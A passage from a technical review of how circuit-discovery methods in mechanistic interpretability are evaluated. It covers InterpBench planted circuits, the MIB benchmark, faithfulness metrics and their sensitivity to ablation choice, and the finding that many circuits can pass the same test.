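They started from an existing technique, interchange intervention training. The researcher assigns each variable of the program to a part of the new network. During training, the researcher copies a variable's value on one input into a run on another input, in both the program and the new network, and penalises any difference between the two outputs. This makes the assigned parts behave like the program's variables, but does not restrict the other parts.

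Suppose a network is meant to compute $3x + 2$, and the unit $a$ is meant to hold $3x$. Training might produce a network with two more units, $b = x$ and $c = -x$, and the output $a + b + c + 2$. The output is correct for every $x$, and copying $a$ from another run changes the output as it should. But copying $b$ from a run with $x = 4$ into a run with $x = 1$ raises the output from 5 to 8, so $b$ affects the output although it is not part of the intended circuit.

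Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for such effects. If $V$ is a unit outside the circuit, $b$ an input with the correct output $y_b$, and $s$ a second input, the penalty is

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; M_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\big),$$

where $M_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ when $V$ has its value from $s$. They trained their 16 main networks until the circuit responded correctly, and the other units had no effect on the answer, in 100% of validation tests. Without the extra penalty, units outside the circuit often had large effects.

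The guarantee covers only values that a unit takes on other inputs. A unit outside the circuit can still contribute a constant to the output, and Gupta and colleagues found that setting such units to zero affected the output.

### Scoring a method against the known circuit

Suppose the true circuit has 10 connections, and a method selects 12 connections, 8 of which are correct. Its precision is 8/12, the share of its selections that are correct. Its recall is 8/10, the share of the true circuit that it found. Selecting more connections usually raises recall and lowers precision, so both depend on where the researcher sets the threshold for selecting a connection.

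To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit has a higher score than a randomly chosen connection from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average. When the circuit is small, AUROC can make a poor ranking look good. If 30 of 1,000 connections are in the circuit and the method ranks 50 others above all 30, the AUROC is still about 0.95, even though none of the top 30 connections is in the circuit.

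On their 16 main networks, Gupta and colleagues compared gradient methods with ACDC, which works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time, and removes those whose patching makes little difference. ACDC recovered the circuits significantly better than plain attribution patching, but not significantly better than attribution patching with integrated gradients. They found that the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the networks were trained to 100% accuracy. If so, plain attribution patching may do worse here than on ordinary models.

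*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that even in a compiled network, the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. In the program that computes the share of "x", one connection runs directly from the input to the working attention head, which uses it only to learn each letter's position. The positions are the same for every input, so patching the connection with its value from another input changes nothing. Setting the value to zero removes the positions and breaks the computation. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching.

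An earlier comparison used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer but searched for it by replacing activations with values from other inputs. None of the three methods it tested, one of which was based on gradients, fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues instead compared the methods with the circuit defined by the same kind of ablation as the search, and all three recovered it perfectly in both of the compiled networks studied.

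### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The benchmark *MIB* (2025) tests methods on four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and on a fifth, small model with a planted circuit for the names task. The four main tasks are the names task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice colour questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions. One track tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable.

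The benchmark scores recovery of the planted circuit by AUROC over connections. The true circuits of the other models are unknown, so for these it measures how well a proposed circuit $C$ works when everything outside it takes its value from a matched second prompt. It calculates the circuit's faithfulness $f(C)$ with the formula Arora and colleagues used for neurons, based on the logit difference between the right answers to the two prompts. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the whole model.

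The benchmark summarises faithfulness over circuits $C_k$ that contain a share $k$ of the model's connections:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher the more strongly a circuit favours the right answer, so it can exceed 1. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower the more closely a circuit behaves like the whole model, including parts that work against the right answer, and its best value is 0.

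In practice, the benchmark measures ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. Circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections cover only about a tenth of the range, although they are the most useful as explanations. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model would have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, about the same as random circuits.

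The table shows the AUROC for the planted circuit (higher is better) and the CMD for some of the other models (lower is better). All methods use values from matched prompts. The benchmark tests two versions of integrated gradients. One blends the two prompts at the input, as Hanna and colleagues do, and the other blends the activations one layer at a time.

| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, names | Llama-3.1, hard science questions |
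|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

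Exact patching was slightly better than the gradient methods on GPT-2 small but much worse on Qwen-2.5. On the planted circuit, it ranked true connections below false ones more than half the time. The small differences in the first column mean little, since there is only one planted circuit and random scores got 0.44 instead of 0.5.

The benchmark paper gives two reasons why an estimate of patching can beat patching itself. First, exact patching is so slow that it had to be run on fewer examples. This adds noise, but noise alone should move the AUROC towards 0.5, not below it. Second, as already mentioned, single patches do not show what a connection does once everything outside the circuit has been replaced.

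This can favour integrated gradients. In the earlier example of two units, either of which is enough to produce the score, exact patching ranks neither above irrelevant units, while integrated gradients give each 0.5. A good circuit needs at least one of the two, so integrated gradients lead to the better circuit even though they estimate the effects of single patches less accurately. The same reasoning may explain why ACDC did well on InterpBench, although it also uses exact patches. ACDC leaves out the connections it has already removed when it tests the next ones, so after removing the first of the two units it would keep the second.

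Scoring whole units instead of connections worked poorly. With attribution patching, the AUROC on the planted circuit fell to 0.30, and the CMD was between 0.28 and 0.69 on the other models. This is probably because including a unit means including all its outgoing connections, so the circuit quickly reaches the size limit. Circuits found with values from matched prompts generally scored better than those found with means or with Li and Janson's best constants. The benchmark tests all circuits with matched prompts, which gives an advantage to circuits found with them.

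### The 2025 shared task

A shared task in 2025 invited researchers to improve on these results. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged four sets of scores. Three came from attribution patching and the two versions of integrated gradients. The fourth came from edge pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which connections a model can do without. They started the pruning from the scores of integrated gradients with blended inputs.

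On the private test data, the combination raised the average CPR from 1.59, for integrated gradients with blended inputs, to 1.83. The average CMD was 0.03 for both. The combination was better at finding connections that support the right answer, but no better at reproducing the model's behaviour. Averaging only the three gradient methods left the average CPR at 1.59, so most of the gain probably came from the pruning, which scored 1.75 by itself. These averages cover GPT-2 small on the names task and Qwen-2.5 on names and multiple choice. None of these has a known circuit, so the scores cannot be used to tell whether the combination found more of the true mechanism.

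### Looking for a variable instead of a circuit

In the second track of *MIB*, the researcher proposes a simple algorithm for a task and looks for the part of the model that represents one of its variables. For two-digit addition, the variable might be the carry. The carry is 1 in $17 + 25$, because the units add up to 12, and 0 in $30 + 47$. If a set of features represents the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such interventions after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

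The benchmark compares several ways of dividing an activation vector into features. A trained mask selects the most useful features from the vector's original coordinates or from a sparse autoencoder, while DAS learns new directions for the variable. The table shows scores averaged over the layers. The variable is the position of the right answer in the list for the science questions, and the country of a city for the additional questions in the last column.

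| Features | Gemma-2, science questions | Llama-3.1, science questions | Llama-3.1, carry | Llama-3.1, country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 43 | 47 | 35 | 47 |
| Original coordinates | 63 | 69 | 47 | 53 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 54 | 55 | 38 | 50 |
| DAS | 76 | 74 | 54 | 58 |

The autoencoder's features did no better than the original coordinates, which *MIB* calls neurons. These are mainly coordinates of the residual stream, not the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues found to be compact units. This result is quite damaging for sparse autoencoders, because individual residual-stream coordinates are a poor unit. But it depends on the particular autoencoders and the variables chosen. DAS has the advantage of learning its directions from the variable it is used to find.

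The carry also shows how badly chosen inputs can make an explanation look right. When the pairs of sums differed only in the carry, the middle layers of Llama-3.1 seemed to represent it at the last token. But in these pairs the tens digit of the answer always changes with the carry, so the features may have represented that digit instead. With random pairs, the effect disappeared. Unlike the planted circuit, the proposed algorithm is only a hypothesis, and the model may not compute a carry at all. A low score can therefore mean either that the method failed or that the variable does not exist.

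### How the ablation changes a faithfulness score

Without a planted circuit, researchers usually judge explanations by their faithfulness. Miller and colleagues examined how stable this measure is for the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which researchers had found by hand for the names task. The original study reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues found that the score ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on whether they ablated units or connections, replaced activations with means or with values from other prompts, and treated token positions separately.

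The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the whole model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 98%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. A good average can also hide large errors on individual prompts. In practice, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference on some prompts.

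Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of defining the task. Mean ablation is more suitable for studying how GPT-2 selects the right name after predicting that the next word should be a name. Researchers should use zero ablation to study how it makes that first prediction, because zero ablation removes that step too.

### When a worse circuit gets the better score

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly. They studied ten InterpBench networks and four tasks for which researchers had found circuits in ordinary language models: the names task, completing a range of years, documenting Python code, and writing acronyms.

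They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, $B$ and $W$, on two measures. Faithfulness $F$ was the negative KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the whole model on 100 prompts. The behavioural score $Q$ was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the whole model on 100 other prompts (for the years task, how often it gave a valid year). A pair is misranked if

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B).$$

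To measure $Q$, they always replaced everything outside the circuit with values from other prompts. For $F$, they used such values, means or zeros.

They first altered the known circuits by swapping anywhere from one component to 75% of the components. With values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4–7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits in the language models and 0.7–16.3% in the planted networks. They used no search method here, so these errors come from the evaluation alone.

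They then ran four search methods 30 times per task. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked two circuits found by the same method. The figures in brackets are the average loss in $Q$, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit in a misranked pair.

| Search method | Language models, values from other prompts | Language models, means | Language models, zeros | Planted networks, values from other prompts |
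|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) | 7.2% (0.3) |
| Integrated gradients | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) | 2.5% (0.1) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) | 8.4% (0.3) |
| Learned mask over connections | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) | 16.2% (0.1) |

Many of these errors are small. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with three sets of replacement values, so in a task with one answer per prompt, a difference of one percentage point is only three answers out of 300, and some of the misrankings may be due to chance. The losses were much larger in some tests with altered circuits. With zeros as the replacement values, the wrong choice lost more than 25 points on average in both the years and acronym tasks. However, $Q$ always used values from other prompts, so part of this disagreement reflects the choice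 of ablation, as in Miller and colleagues' work.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs of the parts that remain, so faithfulness may give higher scores to circuits that tolerate the replacements well. To test this, they took 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts, restored the original values of some connections outside the circuits, and checked whether the ranking became correct. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one set corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

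The replacements therefore contributed to most of these errors. A useful control would run the same search on correctly ranked pairs. If restoring a few values often reversed those rankings too, the 96 corrections might only show that rankings are easy to change.

The planted networks give the most direct evidence on whether a circuit with a high faithfulness score is the true mechanism. When the ablation used values from other prompts, at most 9.3% of comparisons gave a higher faithfulness score to an altered circuit that behaved worse than the planted one, and the average loss was never more than 0.34 points. When the ablation used zeros, the rate reached 77% in one network, and the average loss in another was 61 points. So a high score is much better evidence when the ablation matches the one that defined the circuit. But Geng and colleagues point out that even $Q$ measures only behaviour,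 and a circuit can give the right answers without being the mechanism the model uses.

### Several circuits that pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for all the explanations that pass a given test. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

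Each circuit also had an average of 535.8 interpretations in terms of logic gates. For example, a unit whose value is the sum of the two inputs can be interpreted as OR if values of 1 and 2 count as "on", or as AND if only 2 does. XOR itself can be computed as "$x$ or $y$, but not both", or as "$x$ without $y$, or $y$ without $x$".

The ambiguity remained under stricter causal tests. Méloux and colleagues proposed two algorithms and looked for units that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithms' variables should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In further experiments, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five.

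Some of the 85 circuits may be larger versions of others with harmless connections added, which would make the disagreement less serious. Networks trained on more logic gates at once also had fewer valid explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn far more tasks, so they might have less of this ambiguity. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

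They suggest two responses. The first is to accept several explanations, as long as each predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it. The developers of DAS took a similar position in the dispute about illusory directions. The second is to require more of an explanation, for example that it accounts for every state of the network and justifies leaving a component out. Choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because several can be equally small.

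The strict training used for InterpBench follows a similar idea by penalising any effect from outside the circuit. This may make planted circuits easier to identify than learned ones. The networks are also very small, and each has only one task. When Geng and colleagues combined all four search methods and used values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 18.0% of pairs in the ordinary language models and 8.7% in the planted networks. The tasks and models also differed, so the planting may not explain the difference. Planted circuits may be harder to find in one respect, because their small gradients put plain attribution patching at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues regard their benchmark as a minimum requirement, because a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a large language model.

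### How stable gradient-based circuits are

Geng and colleagues' 30 runs, each with its own random seed and 100 prompts, also show whether a method finds the same circuit again. On the names task, attribution patching with integrated gradients, plain attribution patching and ACDC each produced 30 different circuits in 30 runs. On the acronym task, where a circuit is a set of only eight attention heads, attribution patching with integrated gradients produced four different circuits. Circuits count as different even if only one of 963 connections differs, so these counts are a poor measure of how much the circuits overlap.

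On the names task, the circuits found with integrated gradients gave the same answer as the whole model 98.1% of the time on average, compared with 94.7% for ACDC and 90.5% for plain attribution patching. On the planted networks, integrated gradients averaged at least 99.7% and beat ACDC in all ten tasks. Plain attribution patching was less reliable, averaging only 25.8% in one network.

In each of several planted networks, all 30 runs with integrated gradients gave different circuits that agreed with the whole model 100% of the time, so at most one can be identical to the planted circuit. Some of this variety may be harmless, because the circuits were allowed many connections. In one network, the planted circuit has 30 connections between its parts, but Geng and colleagues had to allow 587 to reproduce everything those parts pass on. Checking which connections recur across runs, and whether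 they are the planted ones, would separate harmless variation from real disagreement about the mechanism.
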